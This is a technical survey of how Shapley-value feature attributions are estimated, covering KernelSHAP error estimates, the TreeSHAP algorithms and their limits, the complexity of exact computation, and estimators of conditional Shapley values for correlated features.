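The original KernelSHAP gave no indication of how accurate its estimates were. Covert and Lee proposed computing several independent estimates from small batches of coalitions as the full sample accumulates. The variance between these estimates, multiplied by the batch size and divided by the total sample size, approximates the variance of the final result. They suggested stopping when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the largest and smallest attributions.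 Since the standard error falls with the square root of the sample size, users can also forecast how many coalitions they will need. If the largest standard error is 5% of the gap after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 1% will take about 25,000 in total.

Covert and Lee had only experimental evidence that the original KernelSHAP follows this square-root rule, but Mayer and Wüthrich have since proved it. For large samples, the estimates follow a normal distribution around the exact Shapley values, with a covariance matrix that one can estimate from a single sample. In a test with four features, the theoretical standard errors closely matched the spread of 1,000 repeated estimates, even at the smallest sample size, 256 coalitions.

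Standard errors are harder to estimate when the sample contains no repeats. An ordinary bootstrap draws new samples with replacement from the original one and measures how much the results vary. This variation does not disappear when the original sample includes every coalition, although the attributions are then exact. Aanes (2026), in *Approximate Shapley value estimation using sampling without replacement and variance estimation*, proposes a "Symmetric bootstrap" to correct this. In each new sample, a coalition appears zero, one or two times. If the original sample contains a fraction $p$ of all coalitions of a given size, the probabilities are

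$$P(0) = P(2) = \frac{1-p}{2}, \qquad P(1) = p.$$

If the sample includes 20 out of 40 coalitions, for example, 5 of them drop out, 10 appear once and 5 appear twice. If it includes all 40, each appears once and the standard error is zero.

Aanes tested the method on life-expectancy data against shapr, an R package for conditional Shapley values. With 16 features and 400 sampled coalitions, the two were about equally accurate, so sampling without repeats brought no visible gain over shapr's improved weighting. The Symmetric bootstrap gave standard errors close to the true ones, while shapr's built-in method gave standard errors that were too small for most features. In a smaller test with five features and 14 coalitions, the Symmetric bootstrap's standard errors were sometimes slightly too small. Both tests used the same data set and a linear model, so it is too early to recommend the method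 in general.

### What to report

All of these standard errors treat the coalition values as exact, so they leave out the error from the background data. An attribution can have a tiny standard error after 100,000 coalitions and still change considerably with a different set of 20 background records. The simplest way to include both errors is to repeat the calculation several times, with new coalitions and a new background sample each time. The standard deviation of the results, divided by the square root of the number of repetitions, is the standard error of their average.

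Anyone who publishes estimated Shapley values should name the sampling method and give the number of model runs, broken down into coalitions and background records. They should also state how they chose the background records, and whether these are a sample from a larger population or the intended comparison group. They should report a standard error for each attribution and say whether it accounts for uncertainty from the background data. If a claim depends on ranking one feature above another, the standard error of the difference between their attributions matters more than the standard error of each.

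## 2018 to 2020: exact values for tree models and the limits of exact computation

Shapley values for models built from decision trees can be computed without sampling coalitions. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the features, such as whether savings exceed 20, and each series of results ends at a leaf, which holds the output. Random forests and gradient-boosted trees combine the outputs of many such trees. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) introduced TreeSHAP, an algorithm that computes Shapley values for these models exactly and quickly. The meaning of the values is less clear, because the 2018 algorithm fills in unknown features in a way that generally matches neither the marginal nor the conditional definition.

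### Following all coalitions down the tree at once

The calculation of $v(S)$ for one coalition starts at the top of the tree. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the explained input. At a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training records that went that way. $v(S)$ is the weighted average of the leaves.

The 2018 paper uses a tree that computes a sickness score. It asks first about cough and then about fever. The score is 0 without a cough, 10 with a cough only and 90 with both symptoms, and each combination of answers accounts for a quarter of the training records. For a patient with both symptoms, the coalition values are:

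| Known features | Share reaching the leaf worth 10 | Share reaching the leaf worth 90 | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/4 | 1/4 | 25 |
| Cough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 50 |
| Fever | 0 | 1/2 | 45 |
| Both | 0 | 1 | 90 |

Cough adds 25 when it comes first and 45 when it comes second, so its attribution is the average, 35. Fever adds 20 when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so its attribution is 30.

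With $n$ features, this method has to go through the tree $2^n$ times. TreeSHAP goes through it once and deals with all coalitions together at each leaf. This is possible because the share of a coalition that reaches a leaf is a product with one factor for each feature on the path. If feature $j$ is known, the factor $o_j$ is 1 when the explained input takes the branch towards the leaf and 0 when it does not. If feature $j$ is unknown, the factor $z_j$ is the share of training records that take that branch. A leaf with value $w$ and $d$ features on its path contributes

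$$w\,(o_i - z_i) \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \frac{k!\,(d-k-1)!}{d!}\, E_k$$

to the attribution of feature $i$. Here $E_k$ is the sum of the shares for all coalitions that contain exactly $k$ of the other features on the path. The algorithm needs a separate total for each size because Shapley's weights depend on the size of the coalition. Features that are not on the path make no difference to the leaf, so they drop out.

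The totals are easy to update on the way down. A coalition of size $k$ either leaves out the new feature $j$ or consists of $j$ and a coalition of size $k-1$, so

$$E_k^{\text{new}} = z_j E_k + o_j E_{k-1}.$$

In the example, the only other feature on cough's path is fever. At the leaf worth 90, $E_0 = 1/2$ and $E_1 = 1$, so cough gets $90 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac34 = 33.75$. At the leaf worth 10, $E_1$ is 0 because the patient's fever leads away from that leaf, and cough gets $10 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14 = 1.25$. The two contributions add up to 35, as before. Fever's contributions are 33.75 and −3.75, which add up to 30.

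At each leaf, TreeSHAP removes feature $i$ from the totals before calculating that feature's contribution. It does this by reversing the update, which takes up to $D$ steps in a tree of depth $D$, and it repeats this for up to $D$ features. It uses the same reversal when a path splits on the same feature twice, so that the feature has a single combined factor. The total running time is proportional to $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves each, compared with $TL2^n$ for evaluating each coalition separately.

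For 1,000 trees of depth 10, $TLD^2$ is about 100 million. Lundberg and colleagues report that TreeSHAP explained a prediction from a model of this size in 0.08 seconds, with 100 input features and therefore about $10^{30}$ coalitions. *Explainable AI for Trees*, a longer paper on the method by Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), estimates that sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time to produce low-error versions of its explanations for a kidney-disease data set with 333 features, even with a single background record.

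### Credit along a single path

The researchers knew of only one earlier method designed to explain individual tree predictions, which Ando Saabas proposed in 2014. It follows the input down the tree and credits each feature with the change in the average output at its split. In the sickness tree, the average rises from 25 to 50 after the question about cough and then to 90 after the question about fever, so cough gets 25 and fever gets 40.

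These are the marginal contributions in one order of the features. A fixed order satisfies consistency, as the section on SHAP explained, but here the order depends on the tree. Lundberg, Erion and Lee compare the sickness tree with another that splits on fever first and outputs 80 for both symptoms and 0 otherwise. Saabas's method gives cough 40 in that tree but only 25 in the sickness tree, even though the sickness tree relies more on cough, since it adds 10 points for a cough alone. Cough's Shapley value correctly rises, from 30 in the other tree to 35 in the sickness tree.

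TreeSHAP can also separate the joint effect of two features from their individual effects. Cough adds 25 without fever and 45 with it, a difference of 20. SHAP interaction values assign half of this difference to each ordering, (cough, fever) and (fever, cough), and leave 25 as the main effect of cough and 20 as that of fever. To calculate these values, the algorithm runs twice for each feature, once with the feature known and once with it unknown, so the running time rises to $TnLD^2$.

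### A version with background data

The 2019 paper added a second version, Independent TreeSHAP, which the shap library calls "interventional". Lundberg and colleagues developed it to explain non-linear transformations of a model's output, such as the model's error on a particular case. It takes replacement values from background records instead of using the training counts.

The algorithm takes one background record at a time and sends it down the tree together with the explained input. Where both give the same answer, they continue along one branch. Where they differ, the algorithm follows both branches and notes whether the feature's value came from the explained input or from the record. Suppose a path to a leaf worth $w$ takes $a$ features from the explained input and $b$ from the record. Only coalitions that contain all of the first group and none of the second reach this leaf. Each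 feature in the first group therefore gains, and each in the second group loses,

$$w\,\frac{(a-1)!\,b!}{(a+b)!} \quad \text{and} \quad w\,\frac{a!\,(b-1)!}{(a+b)!}$$

respectively. For a background record with neither symptom, the leaf worth 90 gives 45 to each feature. The leaf worth 10 takes cough from the patient and fever from the record, so cough gains 5 and fever loses 5. The attributions are 50 and 40.

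These are baseline Shapley values, and their average over the background records is the marginal Shapley value. With one record for each combination of symptoms, the average is 35 for cough and 30 for fever. These values match those in the first version because cough and fever are independent in the data.

The running time is proportional to $TLR$ for $R$ background records. The 2019 paper used 200, and the library's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000. The result is exact for the chosen records, so the only error comes from the background sample.

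### When the tree's shape changes the attributions

With correlated features, the two versions can disagree. The first version can even disagree with itself when two trees compute the same function. Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models*, constructed an example with two features, for which it matters only whether each is low or high. The output is 2.03 if feature 2 is low. If feature 2 is high, the output is 1 when feature 1 is low and 2 when feature 1 is high. The data are distributed as follows:

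| | Feature 2 low | Feature 2 high |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 low | 33% | 27% |
| Feature 1 high | 1% | 39% |

One tree asks about feature 2 first and stops if it is low. The other asks about feature 1 first and then always about feature 2. Their outputs are identical for every input. Take an input with feature 1 low and feature 2 high, which has an output of 1, compared with an average of 1.740. The paper's numbers give:

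| Method | $v$(feature 1) | $v$(feature 2) | Attribution to feature 1 | Attribution to feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training counts, feature 2 first | 1.350 | 1.591 | −0.490 | −0.250 |
| Training counts, feature 1 first | 1.567 | 1.400 | −0.287 | −0.453 |
| Marginal, either tree | 1.350 | 1.400 | −0.395 | −0.345 |
| Conditional on low or high, either tree | 1.567 | 1.591 | −0.382 | −0.358 |

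Feature 1 has almost twice the influence of feature 2 in the first tree, but feature 2 has more influence in the second. The results differ because, in each tree, one of the coalition values is marginal and the other is conditional. A known feature changes the weights of the questions below it, because the algorithm enters a branch that contains only matching records, but it doesn't change the weights of the questions above it. The algorithm therefore treats the features as dependent or independent according to their order in the tree.

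Lundberg told Sundararajan and Najmi by email that the first version assumes the features follow "the distribution generated by the tree". The second tree shows that this is not literally true. It has a leaf for every combination of low and high, so in any distribution that matches its counts, feature 1 is high in 59% of the cases where feature 2 is high. The algorithm instead uses 40%, the proportion in the whole data set, because it reaches the question about feature 1 before the one about feature 2.

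Training produces only one of the two trees, but a few different training records could change which one, reversing the ranking of the features without changing any prediction. Training algorithms usually pick the split that leaves the least variation within the branches, and here the two first splits are almost equally good, leaving variances of about 0.160 and 0.158. More data would not solve the problem, since the values converge to neither the marginal nor the conditional Shapley values.

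When the 2019 paper appeared, the default setting was "tree_path_dependent". By 2023 the shap library had switched the default to "interventional", according to Filom and colleagues. Anyone who reports TreeSHAP values should therefore state which setting they used.

### How hard exact computation is

The first version is fast because it replaces the conditional expectation with something easier to compute. In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020) asked when the original problem can be solved exactly in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. They used the conditional definition and features with a finite number of possible values.

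Their first result assumes that the features are independent, in which case the conditional and marginal definitions coincide. Under this assumption, computing the attributions and computing the model's average output are equally hard, up to a polynomial factor. The average is easy to get from the attributions because they add up to $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$, so subtracting their sum from the prediction $f(x)$ gives the average.

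For the other direction, suppose each feature takes its value from the explained input with probability $q$ and otherwise has a random value. The features are still independent, so a method for computing averages also works for this altered distribution. The average output is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} q^k (1-q)^{n-k} V_k, \qquad V_k = \sum_{|S|=k} v(S).$$

Computing it for $n+1$ different values of $q$ gives $n+1$ linear equations, which determine the totals $V_0, \dots, V_n$. Finding one feature's attribution requires computing the totals for the other features twice, once with that feature fixed at its actual value and once with it random. The attribution is the sum of the differences between the two sets of totals, weighted by Shapley's weights. As in TreeSHAP, one total per coalition size is enough, so there is no need to list the coalitions.

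The average output of a tree is easy to compute when features are independent, because each leaf's probability is a product of the probabilities along its path. Linear models and sums of trees are easy too, but Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that computing the average predicted probability of a logistic regression is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Researchers know of no polynomial-time method for such problems. The result holds even if every combination of feature values is equally likely, and it extends to neural networks with sigmoid activation functions. It applies to explanations of the predicted probability, but Shapley values for the log-odds of a logistic regression are easy to compute because the log-odds are a linear function of the features.

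In the same year, Arenas, Barceló, Bertossi and Monet studied Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates with inputs of 0 or 1. They showed that exact attributions can be computed in polynomial time if a circuit is deterministic and decomposable. In such a circuit, the inputs to an AND gate depend on separate features, so their probabilities multiply. At most one input to an OR gate can be true at a time, so their probabilities add. Van den Broeck and colleagues, whose own theorem covers both uniform distributions and independent features in general, describe the result by Arenas and colleagues in one place as covering only the former and in another as covering the latter.

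Correlated features change the picture completely:

| Assumption about the features | Model | Exact conditional attributions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Linear models, trees and sums of trees, deterministic and decomposable circuits | Polynomial time |
| Independent | Logistic regression (probabilities), sigmoid neural networks | #P-hard |
| Naive Bayes distribution | Even a model that only returns the value of one feature | NP-hard |
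| Distribution of an actual data set | Even models that depend on only one feature | #P-hard |

One of the simplest ways features can be related is a naive Bayes distribution, in which one feature influences all the others, which are otherwise independent. If the model just returns the value of that one feature, the marginal definition gives it all the credit without any calculation. Under the conditional definition, every other feature may also get a share, because each carries information about the first. Deciding whether an attribution under the conditional definition exceeds a given threshold is NP-hard, so a polynomial-time method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which no such method is known.

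The last row is more surprising, because one pass through the records in a data set gives the average output of any model. The difficulty comes from the number of coalitions, each of which selects a different group of matching records. Van den Broeck and colleagues conclude that no correction to TreeSHAP could make it compute exact conditional values for a data set in polynomial time, unless every #P-hard problem of this kind has a fast solution.

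Lundberg and colleagues had written that computing exact Shapley values in trees is not NP-hard. That is correct for the values defined by the tree's own counts, but not for the conditional expectations those values were meant to represent. The second version of TreeSHAP avoids this problem because each background record supplies a fixed value for every missing feature, so the algorithm never has to find the records that match a coalition.

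### Tree algorithms since 2020

Later work on speeding up tree explanations includes Fast TreeSHAP, an improvement to the first version, and an algorithm by Filom and colleagues for marginal values. The latter applies to oblivious trees, which use the same test at every node of a given level. CatBoost, a popular library for boosted trees, builds such trees. The second tree in the previous example is oblivious, and its four leaf counts are enough to work out both marginal coalition values. The first tree, which is not oblivious, tests feature 1 only when feature 2 is high, so its leaf counts are not enough to work out how often feature 1 is high overall.

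For oblivious trees, the algorithm can therefore use the counts from the whole training set in place of a background sample. It computes the attributions for every leaf in advance and stores them in a table. In a tree of depth $D$, this takes on the order of $6^D D$ steps, and each explanation then needs only about $D$ steps per tree. At depth 6, the preparation takes roughly 280,000 steps per tree. Independent TreeSHAP with 200 background records takes about 12,800 steps per tree for every explanation, so the preparation saves computation overall after a few dozen explanations. (These counts leave out constant factors.) At depth 10, the upper end of CatBoost's recommended range, the preparation rises to about 600 million steps per tree, which is worthwhile only when a great many predictions need explaining.

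An exact calculation can still give unstable attributions, because the leaf values are estimates from data. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measures how much the attributions could change if a few more training records arrived with unknown classes. If 20 of the 60 records in a leaf belong to the class of interest, the leaf's value is 20/60. With one more record, it would be either 20/61 or 21/61. The user chooses the total number of extra records, and the method finds the lowest and highest attribution each feature could get.

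This is practical because an attribution is a weighted sum of leaf values, as in the TreeSHAP formula above. Each further record in a leaf has a smaller effect than the last, so the method can place the records one by one, putting each in the leaf where it changes the attribution most. Zhu and colleagues prove that this gives the exact worst case for a single tree. For random forests, the intervals may be wider than necessary. A less cautious variant averages over random placements of the extra records.

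They tried the method on a tree of depth 6 that predicts diabetes with 76% accuracy. For a patient with a negative prediction, the two largest attributions in absolute value were 0.137 for blood glucose and 0.130 for body mass index. With two extra records, the worst-case intervals were 0.133 to 0.141 and 0.122 to 0.135. These intervals overlap, so the order of the two features is uncertain, but both are well above the interval for age, which ends at 0.073. For a second patient, glucose ranked first with an interval of 0.334 to 0.365, and no other feature was above 0.114.

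Overlapping intervals do not prove that the order could change, because the two extremes may require different placements of the extra records. Zhu and colleagues note that a better test would compute an interval for the difference between the two attributions. The method also keeps the questions in the tree fixed, but retraining on the extra records could change them, so a retrained model's attributions may fall outside the intervals.

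## 2019: correlated features and the case for conditional expectations

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by a conditional expectation, but KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP generally do not compute it when features are correlated. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, argued that the explanations can then be very wrong, even for a linear model. They proposed several ways to estimate the conditional expectation. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, made the same argument about neural networks and larger data sets.

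### Inputs that never occur

Replacing features independently can create impossible people, such as the never-married husband in the section on QII. *Why you should care about on-manifold explanations*, an article from Faculty, the company where Frye and colleagues worked, uses the example of a driver's age and driving experience. Mixing two records could produce an 18-year-old who has been driving for 30 years. The training data contain no such drivers, so there is no reason to expect the model's output for one to be sensible, and the attributions average many such outputs.

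Frye and colleagues call these mixed inputs splices and say that they lie off the data manifold, the region where real records are found. A splice of two handwritten digits, for example, combines some pixels from one image with the rest from the other, and usually doesn't look like any digit. Neural networks are known to be unreliable on inputs unlike their training data, and Frye and colleagues consider this "garbage-in-garbage-out" problem the clearest reason to avoid marginal Shapley values. Relying on unrealistic inputs also makes explanations easier to manipulate.

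Aas and colleagues give another reason to use conditional expectations, which applies even if the model behaves well on strange inputs. They want $v(S)$ to be close to the prediction $f(x)$ when only the features in $S$ are known. Of all guesses based on those features, the conditional expectation has the smallest average squared error. If only a driver's age is known, a guess that ignores what her age suggests about her experience will usually be worse.

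### Two correlated features

For example, a model with two features might return only the first, $f(x) = x_1$. The features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The average prediction is therefore 0, and the prediction for the input being explained, (1, 1), is 1.

Three of the four coalition values are the same under both definitions. With nothing known, the expected output is 0, and once $x_1$ is known, it is 1. The definitions differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The marginal definition ignores $x_2$ and uses the overall average of $x_1$, which is 0. The conditional definition uses the average of $x_1$ among cases with $x_2 = 1$. For normal features with these means and variances, this is the correlation multiplied by $x_2$:

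$$\mathbb{E}[X_1 \mid X_2 = 1] = 0.8 \cdot 1 = 0.8.$$

(For other distributions the correlation alone may not determine this average.) Averaging over the two orders gives the marginal Shapley values

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0) = 1, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0,$$

and the conditional ones

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1-0) + \tfrac12(1-0.8) = 0.6, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.8-0) + \tfrac12(1-1) = 0.4.$$

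When $x_2$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 0.8, and $x_1$ adds the remaining 0.2. When $x_1$ comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1, and $x_2$ adds nothing. With a correlation of $\rho$, the conditional values for this input are $1-\rho/2$ and $\rho/2$. They equal the marginal values if $\rho = 0$ and approach (0.5, 0.5) as the features become copies of each other. With a correlation of −0.8 they are 1.4 and −0.4, because $x_1$ is then likely to be negative when $x_2 = 1$.

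*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) notes that many people object to giving $x_2$ any credit, because the model never uses it. Frye and colleagues reply that conditional values measure how much the model depends on the information in a feature, not whether the feature appears in its formula. If the two features are exact copies, models that return $x_1$, $x_2$ or their average give the same output for every real input. The conditional values are (0.5, 0.5) for all three models, while the marginal values are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). Štrumbelj and Kononenko had welcomed such differences between models, but Frye and colleagues consider them a flaw because the models behave identically on the data.

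Splices in this example are also often unrealistic. Among real cases with $x_1 = 1$, only about 0.1% have $x_2$ below −1, but a marginal draw of $x_2$ falls below −1 about 16% of the time. This does no harm here because the model ignores $x_2$, but a flexible model that used both features would have had almost no training data in that region. The two arguments for conditional values are therefore separate, because the definitions disagree in this example even though the model's output is reasonable everywhere.

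### Estimating what the known features imply

Conditional values require the distribution of the unknown features given the known ones, for every coalition. With continuous features, the data may not contain a single record that matches the explained input exactly on even one of them. Aas and colleagues kept KernelSHAP's regression and changed only the way it fills in unknown features. They proposed three basic methods:

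- The Gaussian method assumes that all features follow a joint normal distribution and estimates its means and covariances from the training data. The unknown features are then also normal, with mean $\mu_{\bar S} + \Sigma_{\bar S S}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S - \mu_S)$, where $\mu$ contains the means and $\Sigma$ the covariances. The 0.8 in the example comes from this formula.
- The copula method is for features that are individually far from normal. It replaces each value with the normal value of the same rank, draws the unknown features as in the Gaussian method, and converts the draws back to the original scales. The features keep their own distributions, and only the dependence between them has to resemble that of normal variables.
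- The empirical method makes no assumption about the distribution. It takes the unknown features from training records and gives more weight to records that are close to the explained input on the known features.

In the empirical method, a record at distance $D$ has weight $\exp(-D^2/2\sigma^2)$, where $D$ accounts for the scales and correlations of the known features. If only one feature is known and $\sigma = 0.1$, a record a tenth of a standard deviation away has a weight of 0.61, and one three tenths away has a weight of 0.01. With a small $\sigma$, only close matches count, so the estimate rests on few records and varies a lot. With a large $\sigma$, poor matches count too, and if $\sigma$ is large enough, all records count equally, which gives marginal values again.

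Close matches become rare as the number of known features grows. Aas and colleagues found that the empirical method worked very well with up to about three known features, and that the Gaussian and copula methods were better with more. They therefore also combined the methods, using the empirical one for coalitions of up to three features and either the Gaussian or the copula method for larger coalitions.

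### Simulations and mortgage data

To measure accuracy, Aas and colleagues simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional values. With three normal features and a linear model, KernelSHAP did well when the features were independent, but all the new methods beat it once the correlation exceeded 0.05. The hardest test had ten features with skewed distributions and many extreme values, and a boosted-tree model. The table shows the average absolute error per attribution:

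| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, features drawn independently | 1.182 |
| TreeSHAP | 1.181 |
| Copula | 0.526 |
| Gaussian | 0.377 |
| Empirical | 0.307 |
| Empirical and copula combined | 0.236 |
| Empirical and Gaussian combined | 0.199 |

The best combination reduced KernelSHAP's error by 83%. TreeSHAP did no better than KernelSHAP, although its developers had expected it to account for some of the dependence. Both methods are therefore poor estimators of conditional Shapley values. Aas and colleagues counted every departure from conditional values as an error, so their results can't show that those values explain a model better.

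Aas and colleagues also explained a boosted-tree model that predicts mortgage default from 28 features, such as the average and maximum balance of a customer's accounts over a year. KernelSHAP and the best combined method gave similar attributions to features that were almost independent of the others, but very different ones to strongly correlated features, such as the maximum balance of the checking account. Aas and colleagues then sorted the features into 12 groups by correlation and added up the attributions within each group, because a group's importance can be hard to see when its attribution is split among several similar features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted probability of default the most according to the combined method lowered it the most according to KernelSHAP. Nobody knows the true conditional values for these data, so the case for the combined method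 rests on the simulations.

The Ljubljana group's 2013 overview already included exact conditional probabilities for one type of neural network, so Aas and colleagues slightly overstate their case when they describe their 2019 paper as the first to account for dependence in Shapley explanations of single predictions. Their methods, however, work for any model. In a 2021 follow-up, *Explaining predictive models using Shapley values and non-parametric vine copulas*, Aas, Nagler and colleagues introduced two methods based on vine copulas, which can describe more complicated forms of dependence than the Gaussian copula.

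### Where marginal values go wrong

Frye and colleagues tested the two definitions on a problem with a known answer. They generated records with 20 features, each a noisy reading of the same hidden state of 0 or 1. They made 1% of the records outliers by having the first five features read the opposite state. An isolation forest, a standard method for detecting outliers, classified every record correctly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five largest attributions to the first five features. Marginal values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed much less often at every noise level.

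The marginal method fails here because it creates outliers. Half of all records have the opposite hidden state to the one being explained, so a splice often combines inconsistent features. The forest then flags the splice, even if it contains none of the five unusual values. The result is good evidence that splices can distort an explanation. However, Frye and colleagues had generated the data, so for the conditional values they could draw the unknown features from the true distribution, which is not known in practice.

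They found a related problem when they averaged attributions over a whole data set. For each record they explained the probability that the model assigned to the correct class, so a feature's average attribution is its share of the model's accuracy. One model was a neural network that used eight physical measurements to predict whether an abalone, a type of shellfish, was older than the median. Four of the measurements are weights and three are lengths, all closely correlated. One feature's average attribution was strongly negative when computed with marginal expectations, as though the network would do better without it, while the averages computed with conditional expectations were positive.

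In a third test, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest on survey data to predict whether a person had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no answers about other drugs. With so few possible answers, they could find exact matches in the data and estimate the conditional values directly. They also trained a separate forest for each of the 1,024 coalitions, as the Ljubljana group had done in 2009, and used Shapley's rule to divide the gains in accuracy among the answers. The results agreed with the single forest's conditional values, whereas TreeSHAP's attributions were closer to the marginal ones.

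This agreement arises because conditional values for a very accurate model describe which features are informative about the outcome. If a model predicts the true probability $p(y \mid x)$ of each outcome $y$, averaging its output over the unknown features gives $p(y \mid x_S)$, the best possible prediction from the known features alone. Conditional values are thus useful for studying drug use, but less useful for understanding how this particular forest computes its predictions.

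### A generative model and a surrogate

The methods of Aas and colleagues are hard to apply to images, where a coalition can contain hundreds of pixels. Frye and colleagues used neural networks instead. Their first method trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and reconstructs the record from them. A second encoder learns to predict these numbers from the known features alone. For a given coalition, the method samples sets of these numbers using the second encoder, reconstructs a complete record from each set, and averages the outputs of the model being explained on those records. The autoencoder depends only on the data, so it can be reused for any model trained on the same data.

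Their other method never generates the missing features. It trains a surrogate, a network that predicts the original model's output from incomplete inputs:

1. Take a real record and run the original model on it.
2. Draw a coalition at random, using Shapley's weights.
3. Replace the features outside the coalition with a value that never occurs in the data, such as −1.
4. Train the surrogate to predict the original model's output from this masked record, with squared error as the penalty.

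The surrogate is trained on many records that look the same after masking but have different outputs, so its best prediction is their average. In the bank example of the first section, the two applicants with an income of 40 have scores of 60 and 120. A surrogate given only the income minimizes its squared error by predicting 90, which is the conditional value of knowing income. In the experiments, the surrogate needed about a tenth as many model evaluations as the autoencoder for the same precision, but each new model requires a new surrogate.

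The same reasoning makes it possible to compare estimators on real data, where the true values are unknown. One measures the average squared difference between the full prediction $f(x)$ and the estimate $\hat v(S)$. Even a perfect estimate leaves some error, since the known features do not fully determine the prediction, but that part is the same for every method. Frye and colleagues report:

| Data set | Independent draws | Autoencoder | Surrogate | Exact matches |
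|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | – |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | – |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | – |

On the drug data, where the lowest possible error is 0.0436, the autoencoder removed about half of the avoidable error of independent draws, and the surrogate removed about 97%. This measure scores estimates by how close they are to the conditional expectation, so independent draws were bound to do badly on it when features are correlated. For the digits, the conditional attributions traced the handwritten strokes more clearly than the marginal ones, which were fainter and more scattered.

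### Which estimator suits which data

*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) compared these methods with many others. Some sample the unknown features and average the model's outputs. The rest use regression to predict the model's output from the known features, with either a separate regression for each coalition or one surrogate for all coalitions. The separate regressions resemble the retraining method of 2009, but they predict the model's output instead of the original outcome, so they still explain the model in use.

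In the simulations, the models had eight normally distributed features and 1,000 training records. Methods that assumed the right distribution were usually the most accurate. When the data came from a skewed distribution, the Gaussian method lost this advantage, and an improved autoencoder was generally second only to the method that assumed the true distribution. Drawing features independently worked well when they were uncorrelated but was often the worst choice when they were strongly correlated. It did relatively better with only 100 training records, probably because that is too few to learn how the features depend on one another.

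For real data, Olsen and colleagues used Frye and colleagues' measure of error. In the simulations it had ranked the methods in nearly the same order as their actual errors. A selection of the results:

| Method | Abalone | Diabetes | Red wine | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Empirical | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
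| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Improved autoencoder | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate linear regressions | 1.684 | 0.126 | 0.146 | 0.043 |
| Separate projection pursuit regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
| Separate CatBoost models | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
| Surrogate of Frye and colleagues | 1.244 | 0.154 | 0.170 | 0.085 |

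In each column, a regression of the same type as the explained model has the lowest error or ties for it. The abalone model was a projection pursuit regression, which adds up smooth curves of weighted sums of the features. The diabetes model was linear, the wine model was a random forest and the income model came from CatBoost. Conditional estimation mattered most for abalone, where the average correlation between features was 0.89. The autoencoder's error was always close to the lowest, so it is a good choice when nobody knows which regression would fit.

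The surrogate did worse than independent draws on the wine and census data, although it had been the best method in Frye and colleagues' test on census data. The two tests differed in implementation and in the models being explained, and Olsen and colleagues evaluated the census results on only 162 people. Their own surrogate, which they trained differently, had a census error of 0.045 instead of 0.085, so a surrogate's accuracy seems to depend heavily on how it is trained. Olsen and colleagues also tuned the settings of the regression methods but not those of the empirical, Gaussian, copula and autoencoder methods, and they acknowledge that this gave regression an advantage.

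Running time can matter as much as accuracy. In one simulation, the Gaussian method took 37 minutes of processor time to explain 250 predictions, nearly all of it spent running the explained model 15.9 million times. Separate projection pursuit regressions took less than two minutes, including training, and could then explain further predictions almost instantly. But a model with 14 features requires 16,382 separate regressions. On the census data, the CatBoost regressions took 35 days of processor time, compared with five and a half days for the autoencoder, which was almost as accurate.

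Olsen and colleagues recommend independent draws if the features are almost independent, and a Gaussian or similar method if its assumptions roughly hold. Otherwise they suggest a generative method, such as the autoencoder, or separate regressions of the same form as the model. Regression suits a company that has one model and many predictions to explain. Researchers who want to explain several models trained on the same data are better served by methods that draw the missing features, because the draws can be reused.

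### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

Which definition people use often depends on their software. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that the shap package estimates mainly marginal values, while shapr estimates conditional ones. The software paper *shapr* (2025) presents the package for R and Python.

Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, avoided training thousands of regressions by using TabPFN, a neural network that its developers had already trained on more than 100 million artificial data sets. TabPFN takes a table of examples as input and predicts new cases without further training, so a user only has to give it a different set of columns for each coalition. In a simulation with normally distributed features, it was more accurate than the generative methods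 at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, but less accurate than methods that assumed a normal distribution. Over all their tests, Olsen and Christensen report that TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases and only slightly worse than the best in the rest, and that it took a fraction of the time. It did best when the explained model was smooth. They tested only data sets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition, so the results do not show how well the approach works with hundreds of features.

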